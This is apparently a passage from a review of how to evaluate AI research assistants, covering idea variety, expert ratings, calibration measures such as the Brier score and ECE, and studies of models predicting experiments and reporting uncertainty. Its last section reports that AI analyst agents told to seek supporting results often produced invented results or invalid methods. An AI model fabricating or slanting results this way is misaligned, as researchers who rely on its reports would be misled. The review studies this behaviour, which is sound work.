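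Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. The three stronger models, o3 and the two versions of gpt-oss, planned 3.5 distinct types per task on average, compared with 2.8 for the other three. This doesn't show that variety caused the success, because a more capable model might both know more methods and write better code.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks. They compared standard agents, whose instructions encouraged varied ideas, with agents instructed to propose similar ones. Under the second set of instructions, the share of tasks on which an agent tried at most two types rose from 40% to 70%. The proportion of attempts that earned a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

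About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use T5, a language model they could not get to work in the time allowed. The standard agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. The share of tasks with any valid entry fell from 98% to 92% and 90%. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having alternatives when the agent could not carry out an idea, and an agent that was better at programming might need them less.

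The altered instructions also removed a cue to start with a simple solution and move on to more complex ones, and that alone could have lowered performance. In a separate test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and found no effect on medals. The experiment with altered instructions only reduced variety, so it doesn't show that adding variety would help.

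Variety is unusually easy to use in a competition, because the agent can score each attempt and keep the best. On the ward, each hypothesis may take weeks to test, so eight additional causes would help only if the team could tell which ones were worth testing.

### Ratings before and after the research

Teams usually make that choice by asking experts to rate the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings predict the quality of the finished research. They took ideas from their 2024 study, in which reviewers rated ideas from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent as more novel than human ones, and randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper, which expert reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

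| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished below the human ideas, but this difference was not statistically significant when the analysis used one average score per project. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but weak evidence that they were worse.

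Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see the results, missing comparisons and computing costs. Some changes during the research may also have hurt the AI ideas. Six of these ideas had proposed evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Removing those six from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

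For most scores, the ratings before and after the ideas were tested were only weakly correlated, so the early ratings did not predict well which projects would succeed. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the agent used a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But the gap arises because a rating of an untested idea includes a guess about the result, and that applies widely. A developer who reports nothing but such ratings has shown only that a tool's hypotheses are appealing, and a team that discards every hypothesis with a low rating may lose some of its best ones.

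One remedy is to test a sample of hypotheses that includes some with low ratings. Kanke attempted every proposed experiment, even those the agents had ranked last. The agents' first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written first. When a sound experiment did not produce the predicted result, the reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time. A hypothesis can therefore be worth including even if it proves false. For example, if a test rules out poor hand hygiene on the ward, the team can stop retraining staff and start checking the water.

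## Calibration: whether confidence matches results

A team that can test only a few hypotheses needs to know how likely each one is to hold, and an AI research assistant can attach a probability to every hypothesis it proposes. Those probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the hypotheses given a 70% probability hold, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to hypotheses that hold than to those that fail.

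An assistant can be well calibrated without ranking true claims above false ones, and vice versa. If half of its claims hold and it gives every one of them 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the team choose between them. If it gives 40% to every claim that holds and 30% to every claim that fails, it ranks them perfectly, but anyone who took the numbers literally would dismiss every true claim as unlikely.

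### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, measures the distance between forecasts and outcomes. The evaluator codes each outcome yᵢ as 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. For N claims with stated probabilities pᵢ:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails, so a lower score is better. If an assistant makes ten claims about a hospital ward and gives each a probability of 90%, but only six hold, each claim that holds adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each that fails adds 0.9² = 0.81. The score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Had the assistant stated 60% for every claim, it would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Stating 50% for every claim, which expresses no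 view either way, always scores 0.25, so the 90% forecasts scored worse than that.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better. The ten claims score 0.98 at 90%, 0.67 at 60% and 0.69 at 50%, so the order is the same.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A false claim made with 99% confidence adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the logarithmic total. At 100%, the penalties are 1 and infinity. The logarithmic score therefore suits decisions where a confident error could do great harm, but one such error can outweigh a hundred good forecasts.

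### Why honest probabilities score best

Both scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best score they can expect only by stating the probability they actually hold. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim has probability q of being true but states p. The expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. The term (p − q)² penalizes misreporting and is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

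Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the evaluator used the distance between p and y without squaring it, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Training an assistant with that rule would teach it to exaggerate its confidence. Counting correct answers has a different fault, since it gives a correct guess the same credit as a well-founded answer.

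A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but it can't make them well informed. Someone who believes 90% when the right figure is 60% will report 90% and get a poor score.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

A single Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. The evaluator groups together all claims with the same stated probability. Let nₖ be the number of claims in group k, pₖ their stated probability, oₖ the share that held, and ō the share of all N claims that held. Then:

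Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero when every group's stated probability matches the fraction of its claims that hold. The second sum, which is subtracted, is the resolution, which grows as the forecaster better separates claims that usually hold from claims that usually fail. The last term is the uncertainty of the questions, which is greatest when half the claims hold.

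| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90%; 60% hold | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Always 60%; 60% hold | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always 50%; half hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% for half the claims and 20% for the rest; 80% and 20% hold | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 40% and 5% for those same two groups | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

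The forecaster who always says 50% and the one who says 80% or 20% are both calibrated, but only the second helps the team decide what to test, because it distinguishes between claims. The forecaster in the bottom row makes the same distinctions but scores no better than a constant 50%, because the probabilities it gives are too low.

The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A constant forecast gets 0.5, and the forecasters in the bottom two rows both get 0.80.

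Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks only at calibration. The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's average probability with the share of its claims that held:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share that held in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

The forecasts of 90% have an ECE of 0.30, and all three calibrated forecasters have an ECE of 0. ECE doesn't distinguish a constant forecast of 50% from informative calibrated forecasts, so a developer who relied on it alone could end up with an assistant that gives every hypothesis the same probability.

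ECE also depends on the bins and the number of claims. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to ten independent claims usually won't see exactly seven turn out true, and will get an average ECE of 0.11 from chance alone. Ten hypotheses about one ward provide even less evidence than ten independent claims, since Tool A's eight variants of poor hygiene may well all be right or all be wrong.

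If past outcomes are available, the evaluator can correct a forecaster's probabilities. In the bottom row, replacing every 40% with 80% and every 5% with 20% would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. This only works when the original forecasts distinguish between claims, and some corrections remove those distinctions. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that models' confidence was consistently mismatched with their correctness across 14 social-science measures, and that standard corrections can make resolution collapse. When this happens, the corrected probabilities match the average result but give little information about any particular one.

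### Probabilities over rival hypotheses

If only one of several hypotheses can be true, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If an assistant gives 60% to each of five rival causes of the ward's infections, the total is 300%, so it is clear even without data that some of those probabilities are wrong.

When a model's probabilities for a set of options do not add up to 1, evaluators often divide each one by the total, which turns five 60% forecasts into five of 20%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Rescaling makes scoring possible but hides an error that a research team would want to know about, so the evaluator should report the original total as well.

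The hypotheses must also be mutually exclusive, but poor hand hygiene and a resistant strain could both contribute to the rise. The team can either ask for the main cause, so that only one hypothesis can be right, or score each hypothesis as a separate yes-or-no claim, in which case the probabilities need not sum to 100%.

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a set of hypotheses may not include the right answer. If the real cause is faulty ventilation, which is on neither tool's list, Tool B will have given all of its probability to false hypotheses, no matter how it divided it among its five causes. The assistant should therefore reserve some probability for "none of these", which the evaluator can check like any other probability. If the true cause was missing from the assistant's list in three of ten past outbreaks, the probability it reserves should average about 30%. The hit rate at k allows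 a similar check. An assistant whose first three hypotheses include the true cause in 60% of cases should not give those three a combined 90%.

The Brier score extends to questions with several options. For each option, the evaluator squares the difference between its probability and its outcome, coded 1 for the true option and 0 for the rest, then adds up the squares. The total runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in which higher is better, 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², where P(y) is the probability given to the true option and the sum covers all the options.

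Suppose Tool B gives 90% to hygiene, 2% to each of the other four causes and 2% to "none of these". It scores 0.01 if hygiene is the cause and 1.77 otherwise. A more cautious assistant that gives 40% to hygiene and 12% to each alternative scores 0.43 if hygiene is the cause and 0.99 otherwise. Tool B's forecast does better on average only if hygiene is the cause in more than 65% of such cases.

Many hypotheses never get an outcome, and those that do are not a random sample. If a team tests the 20 easiest of an assistant's 100 hypotheses, good calibration on those 20 is weak evidence about the other 80. Evaluators can get more outcomes by asking for the probability of a specific result instead of the probability that the whole hypothesis is true. For example, the hypothesis that hygiene is the main cause of infections may stay in dispute for years, but a team can check in April whether infections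 in March were most frequent on the shifts that used the least hand gel. The two probabilities can differ, because a hypothesis may be true even though one prediction drawn from it fails.

### Where the outcomes come from

The outcomes in a calibration test have to be available to the evaluator but unknown to the assistant. There are several ways to arrange this:

- *Recent publications*: the evaluator turns papers that appeared after the model's training into questions. This can supply hundreds of questions quickly, but they come from experiments that somebody chose to publish, which may have clearer results than most.
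- *Unpublished experiments*: a laboratory withholds its results until the assistant has answered. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, a test of how well models read scientific images, drew partly on unpublished laboratory data and checked that the tasks were not online. Few laboratories have hundreds of suitable results to spare.
- *Replications*: another team repeats a published experiment. The new result can't be in the training data of a model that predates it, although the original finding can. A failed replication may also reflect a change in materials or conditions.
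- *Registered forecasts*: the evaluator records the assistant's probabilities, with a date and a rule for deciding the outcome, before anyone runs the experiment. This is the safest arrangement, but results may take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

As with the hit rate at k, the test is invalid if the results are in the training data, because the assistant could remember them. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that only 58 of 177 papers in its field discussed this problem.

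*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on models that simulate people in experiments, accepts only three ways to rule out the possibility that a model saw the cases in training. Researchers can train their own model, use one whose training data they can inspect, or study only cases they can show are newer than the training data.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test based on clinical trials. Researchers would give a model the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed trials and ask it to estimate each one's chance of success. Clinical trials are attractive for this purpose because their registries include failures that journals might not publish. The paper predicts that models will overestimate the chances of success because the literature they were trained on favours positive results, but nobody has yet reported results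 from the test. Because the trials are already complete, researchers would also need to exclude any whose results could have been available to the model.

### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which experimental results they can predict. Specialists wrote 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments reported in papers published after 31 March 2025. Each question described the set-up and the measurements and asked what happened. Some questions offered three or four options, some required a written answer, and some required a number within an acceptable range. The models could not search the web.

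The researchers tested 15 models: o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2; Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro; Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen 3 32B and 235B; and DeepSeek v3. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. Human experts, who answered questions in their own specialities, got about 20% right.

Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models' ratings of their own confidence and of each question's difficulty predicted their accuracy no better.

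An expert's judgement is therefore much more useful than the similar overall accuracy suggests, because a laboratory could act on the confident predictions and run experiments for the rest. Confident predictions are uncommon, though. If experts were right 20% of the time overall and never fell below 5% at any rating, at most about a fifth of their answers can have had the highest rating.

The models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as predictable. So some questions were more predictable for the models than others, but the models failed to identify which. A team could therefore have a specialist decide which of an assistant's predictions to rely on.

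More information did not help the models estimate their own accuracy. Giving them background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average but hardly changed their confidence. When the models wrote their own background facts first, most became less accurate.

Sehwag and colleagues describe these results as a failure of calibration. Strictly, they show a failure of discrimination, because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability and can't be compared with a frequency. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the tested models, also graded the written answers, but using GPT-5.2 as the grader didn't change accuracy significantly.

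### Judging hypotheses from biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that can measure calibration and discrimination separately because models answer with probabilities. It converts published data into 96,000 hypotheses of three kinds: that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, that certain cancer cells depend on a gene, or that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that a withheld experiment supports the hypothesis.

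The researchers balanced the data so that half the hypotheses have support, and always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, none of which had special training for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 distinguished supported from unsupported hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. All three models had worse Brier scores than a constant 50% prediction, though the researchers call the scores comparable.

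The cause was poor calibration. The models' probabilities were systematically lower than the share of hypotheses that had support, much like the forecasts of 40% and 5% in the earlier table. This may be partly because the models' probabilities reflect an assumption that most proposed effects are absent, which is reasonable in general but wrong for a set that researchers have balanced. But telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made discrimination worse, so a mistaken starting point can't be the full explanation.

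Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, with proper scoring rules. They trained two versions with the reward 1 − (p − y)², which is highest when the Brier score is lowest, and these had the best calibration. They trained a third, which produces a probability directly instead of writing it as text, on a form of the logarithmic score. Its calibration error was about twice that of the other two (0.066 against 0.032), but it had the best AUROC (0.820), and this better discrimination outweighed its poorer calibration enough to give it the best Brier score (0.177).

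Correcting the untrained models' probabilities afterwards brought their calibration close to Ibis0's. The correction required known outcomes, and it couldn't improve discrimination because it kept the hypotheses in the same order.

The benefits of training only partly carried over to new kinds of hypothesis. When the researchers trained the third version on two of the three kinds and tested it on the other, it kept between 26% and 70% of the performance it had when trained on all three. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. The calibration may have carried over only because exactly half of the hypotheses of each kind were true. In a laboratory where only one hypothesis in ten is true, the same model could be badly overoptimistic.

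Better probabilities can also help a team choose its next experiment. For each candidate experiment, the researchers' program considered a positive and a negative result, calculated how much each would reduce Ibis0's uncertainty, and picked the experiment with the largest expected reduction. The chosen experiment provided 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 when a model chose an experiment directly. One bit is the uncertainty of a 50% chance, so 0.155 bits is roughly a move from 50% to 73%, and 0.062 bits is roughly a move from 50% to 65%.

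That comparison may favour the method, because another version of Ibis0 measured the information for every method. On a different measure, how quickly the probability of the right conclusion rose, the method only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5. Ibis0 also did no better than other models when the researchers asked it which experiment to run, and its calibration was useful only when a program used its probabilities.

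### Forecasting which research idea will succeed

In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, expert ratings only weakly predicted how research ideas would turn out. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested whether a model could learn from past results to make better predictions. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in natural language processing. For each pair, the model is given a research goal and descriptions of the two methods, without their names or results, and predicts which one scored higher.

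Models often choose whichever idea comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Random guessing is correct 25% of the time under that rule.

| Model | Language-processing pairs | Pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, answering directly | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25.3% | 12.6% |
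| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first (best on other fields) | 71.4% | 49.1% |

Training gave a small model a large advantage over GPT-5 on the kind of question it was trained on, but almost none in other fields such as speech synthesis. Some of GPT-5's errors came from changing its choice when the two ideas swapped order, rather than from consistently preferring the wrong one. When it chose the same idea in both orders, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained to answer directly.

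The trained model had also partly learned that newer methods usually win. It was right on 85% of pairs in which the newer idea was better, but only 70% of those in which the older one was. Newer methods do usually win on leaderboards, but that pattern doesn't help a team choose among ten hypotheses that an assistant wrote at the same time.

The study also shows why an evaluator should report more than one measure. Training Qwen3-8B to answer directly improved its Brier score from 0.251 to 0.168 but worsened its ECE from 0.094 to 0.139. The model became much better at picking winners (discrimination), but its probabilities matched the results less well. Mule and colleagues describe this model as the best calibrated largely because of its Brier score, but the improvement in that score must have come from discrimination. These probabilities came from the model's internal weighting of the two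 possible answers, and a model asked to state a probability might give different figures.

### Why models look overconfident in one test and underconfident in another

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic problems and reading comprehension. The models were DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on the hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on the science trivia and reading comprehension.

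To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the correct probability for each guess from official American life tables. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

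Between the hardest and easiest questions, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but the models' stated probability rose by only 46. Psychologists have long found the same hard–easy effect in people. If an assistant's confidence always equals 40% plus half its true accuracy, it will state 85% when it is right 90% of the time and 50% when it is right 20% of the time. An evaluator who used only easy questions would call this assistant underconfident, and one who used only hard questions would call it overconfident, even though only the questions differed.

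Models vary in how strongly they show the effect. On the age questions, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Their stated probabilities also correlated much more closely with the true ones (0.94 against 0.48). Reasoning may explain the difference, but the two groups also differ in size and age. Difficulty is also easier to judge on these questions than on most research questions, because a margin of one year is plainly harder to meet than a margin of 20. On a graduate economics exam, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models could identify the very hardest problems as hard, but on the rest, their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success.

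Researchers also use "underconfident" in different ways. Suppose a model gives each of several hypotheses a 10% chance of being true, and 40% of them are true. Igoe and colleagues would call the model underconfident because its stated probability is below the observed frequency. Michael and colleagues measure confidence in the model's preferred answer, which here is "false". The model gave that answer with 90% confidence and was right 60% of the time, so by their measure it is overconfident. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by reporting whether the stated probabilities were too high or too low, and for which claims.

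Averages can also hide changes in an agent's calibration during a long task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. They found that agents were overconfident late in a task, but this overconfidence was not visible when they pooled all the steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

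Good calibration at every step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task either. If an agent completes each of five steps correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole analysis is right 59% of the time. If all its errors occur in the same runs, the analysis is right 90% of the time. An agent that correctly states 90% confidence at each step could therefore be far too confident in its conclusion, and an evaluator can detect this only by scoring the conclusion separately.

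## How well a tool reports its uncertainty

A well-calibrated AI research assistant can still mislead its readers. Suppose the infection-control team asks for a number, and the assistant gives a well-calibrated 55% chance that poor hand hygiene is the main cause of the rise in infections. If its written report states that "poor hand hygiene explains the rise", the team will be nearly certain of it. The scoring rules used to test calibration apply only to the 55%, even though the team acts on the report's wording. An evaluator therefore has to test what readers learn from the report as well as the probabilities the tool gives when asked.

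*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a hypothesis from the claim a report makes about it. "Hygiene may have contributed on the night shift" and "hygiene caused the rise" concern the same hypothesis, but the second claim is stronger and covers more cases. Li calls the shift from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger, unsupported one "claim drift".

Li's framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that it improves real reports. Its practical rule is to pair each conclusion with the stronger conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. For a multi-agent system such as Robin, Li would accept the claim that a drug candidate has support under the reported search and laboratory conditions, paired with a statement that nobody has validated the drug as a therapy.

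### What a good report contains

A good report covers five items. The table gives an example of each from the ward and a way to score it.

| Item | Example from the ward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence for each claim | Gel use fell on two shifts, but nobody has observed hand-washing | Gap between the probability that readers take from the report and the one that the evidence supports |
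| Sources that disagree | Laboratory records show more testing since January | Share of the known conflicting sources that the report names |
| Untested assumptions | Every positive test represents a sick patient | Share of the assumptions behind the analysis that the report states |
| What would change the conclusion | No rise among patients with symptoms would count against hygiene | Share of made-up new results on which two readers agree whether the conclusion still stands |
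| Spread across other defensible analyses | Five analyses in ten find a clear rise | Gap between the share that the report gives and the share that reruns produce |

To score how well a report conveys the strength of its evidence, the evaluator can show one specialist the evidence without the report and show a colleague the report without the evidence. If the specialist gives the hygiene explanation a 55% probability and the colleague gives it 90%, the report's wording has added 35 percentage points. Because the specialist may be wrong, the evaluator should instead compare the colleague's estimate with the true outcome where it is known.

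A tool could score well on the middle three items by listing every possible caveat, but readers may miss the one about testing in a list of forty. The evaluator should therefore also calculate what share of the listed caveats matter, for example by checking whether the conclusion changes when the assumption behind a caveat changes.

Software can help score the assumptions in a data analysis, because the analyst's code records every choice. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract the decisions from an analyst's code and link them to statements in the accompanying text. It compared 204 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 19 by human teams, all addressing the same question about football referees.

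The text alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. When the text mentioned a decision, it matched the code 92% of the time for the AI analyses and 85% for the human ones. The text omitted only 7–9% of decisions entirely, so vague phrases such as "we adjusted for the usual factors" may account for much of the remaining loss. The AI reports were more complete, but 19 teams are a small sample and a language model did the matching.

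Another test of disclosure is whether someone else can get the same numbers from the report. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code (running on Opus 4.7) and Codex (running on GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Given only the original paper's description of its methods, the agents matched the sign and statistical significance of 69% and 78% of the coefficients, but the exact values of about 1% or fewer. Given the original code, both matched every value. Four choices about the sample, such as how to treat the value that marked missing income, were in the code but not in the paper.

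Human reports of uncertainty are the right baseline for a tool, but they set a low standard. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents pick the four to six analytical choices that most threatened the main claim of each of 324 papers. The papers did not discuss 42% of those choices.

### Words that stand for probabilities

Most reports express uncertainty in words such as "probably" and "may", which readers interpret as very different probabilities. In the early 1950s, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

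A fixed scale can give words such as "likely" a definite meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. If an assistant uses such a scale, an evaluator can test its words the same way as its numbers, by counting how many of the claims marked "likely" are true. The evaluator should also ask readers what probability they took each word to mean, because some will ignore the scale.

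Vague wording can also destroy discrimination. Suppose an assistant correctly assigns a probability of 80% to half its claims and 20% to the rest. If it uses "may" in every claim and readers take that to mean 50%, they can't tell which claims are more likely to be true.

A different problem arises when a summary of earlier research keeps a finding but omits its limits. A paper might report that new gel dispensers reduced infections on one surgical ward over six weeks. Summarizing this as "Gel dispensers reduce infections" drops the setting and duration, and turns a past result into a general rule. Adding "may" would weaken the claim without restoring the setting or duration.

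To score a summary, the evaluator can list the limits stated in the paper, such as who took part, where, for how long and in what kind of study, and count how many the summary keeps. The evaluator should separately count claims that are broader than the paper's. A summary that keeps three of four limits may still mislead if its headline refers to all hospitals when the paper studied only some.

### Confidence scores in a deep-research agent

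Some tools attach numerical confidence scores to their claims. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) presents one such tool, a deep-research agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report. The agent divides a topic into sections and turns each section into narrow questions. For each question, a search model repeatedly reasons, searches and reads, updating its confidence after each step. The agent then assembles the answers into a report. It uses GPT-4o for the planning and writing.

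The developers trained the search model for both accuracy and suitable confidence. Yuan and colleagues describe the confidence score as a measure of how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, which isn't the same as the probability that the final answer is right. For example, five websites that repeat the same mistaken figure would consistently support a wrong conclusion.

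In one of their published examples, the agent searched for the principles of the Chinese investor Duan Yongping, and its score after the first search was 3. It then opened a result that contained only a sentence already displayed on the search page, and the score rose to 8. After another search, the score fell to 5. The rise to 8 came without any new information, though one example can't show how often this happens.

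Yuan and colleagues tested the calibration of a search model on xBench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions. Its normalised expected calibration error was 0.34 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.36 of Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six other models compared. The worst had an error of 0.53. On a separate set of hard science questions, the search model answered 61.6% correctly, compared with 54.0% for the best of the others.

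The evaluation used 100 research tasks and graded the finished reports only on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. The agent scored 34.1, while the seven specialised deep-research agents in the comparison scored between 38.2 and 48.9. None of these criteria measures whether claims with high confidence scores were true more often than claims with low ones.

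The calibration result therefore applies to short questions and may not hold for the claims in a report. The researchers note that the agent was more confident about quantitative and scientific facts than about philosophy or policy. That is sensible, but a score based only on the topic would show the same pattern. They also conclude that the method significantly increases users' trust, although their main experiments involved no users. Greater trust would be an improvement only if users relied more on the true claims and less on the false ones. An evaluator could test this by having specialists check a sample of claims at each confidence level, then asking readers which claims they would rely on with and without the scores.

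### What a standard error leaves out

Data analysis already has a standard way to report uncertainty. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the analyst collected new samples of the same size and analysed them the same way. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

The standard error doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of analysis. Another analyst might exclude different patients, adjust for different factors or compare different months, and get a different answer from the same data. A many-analysts study measures this variation by giving several analysts the same data and hypothesis. In one of the best known, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 of them found significant evidence that they do.

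An invented example compares the two kinds of uncertainty. The infection-control team asks an assistant how much infections have risen. The assistant estimates a rise of 2.0 per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day), with a standard error of 0.5 and a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.0. The team then runs ten defensible analyses, including the original, and each has a standard error of 0.5.

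| What counts as an infection | Estimated rise in five analyses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every positive test | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Only positive tests in patients with symptoms | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 |

Five of the ten estimates lie outside the reported interval. All ten are positive, but only the five that count every positive test as an infection are clearly different from zero. The middle half of the estimates spans 1.6 (the interquartile range), more than three times the standard error. The definition of an infection accounts for 97% of the variance between the estimates, and all the other choices account for the rest.

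The team could combine both kinds of uncertainty in one wider interval. The average of the ten estimates is 1.2 and their standard deviation is 0.81, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.81²) = 0.95, and the interval runs from −0.7 to 3.1. This interval is more cautious than the original, but it hides the most useful finding, which is that the answer depends on whether patients without symptoms count. A better report would explain this and give both averages. If the laboratory has started testing more of those patients, much of the apparent rise may be due to the extra testing.

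### How the model and the prompt change the conclusion

Human many-analysts studies take months or years to organise, but agents can do the same work in hours. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses on three datasets: the data on football referees, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American surveys of television viewing and political views. The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate for each, so the agents could not disagree merely because they had measured different things.

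The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B or Qwen3 235B. Each agent received one of five personas. The neutral persona had no view of the hypothesis, the sceptical one called it implausible, and the favourable one called it plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting results, one within normal research practice and one more aggressively.

Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the full record of each analysis and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods. It passed 3,303 analyses, or 67%. It rejected 21–23% of the analyses from the neutral, sceptical and favourable personas, but more than half of those from agents told to seek support.

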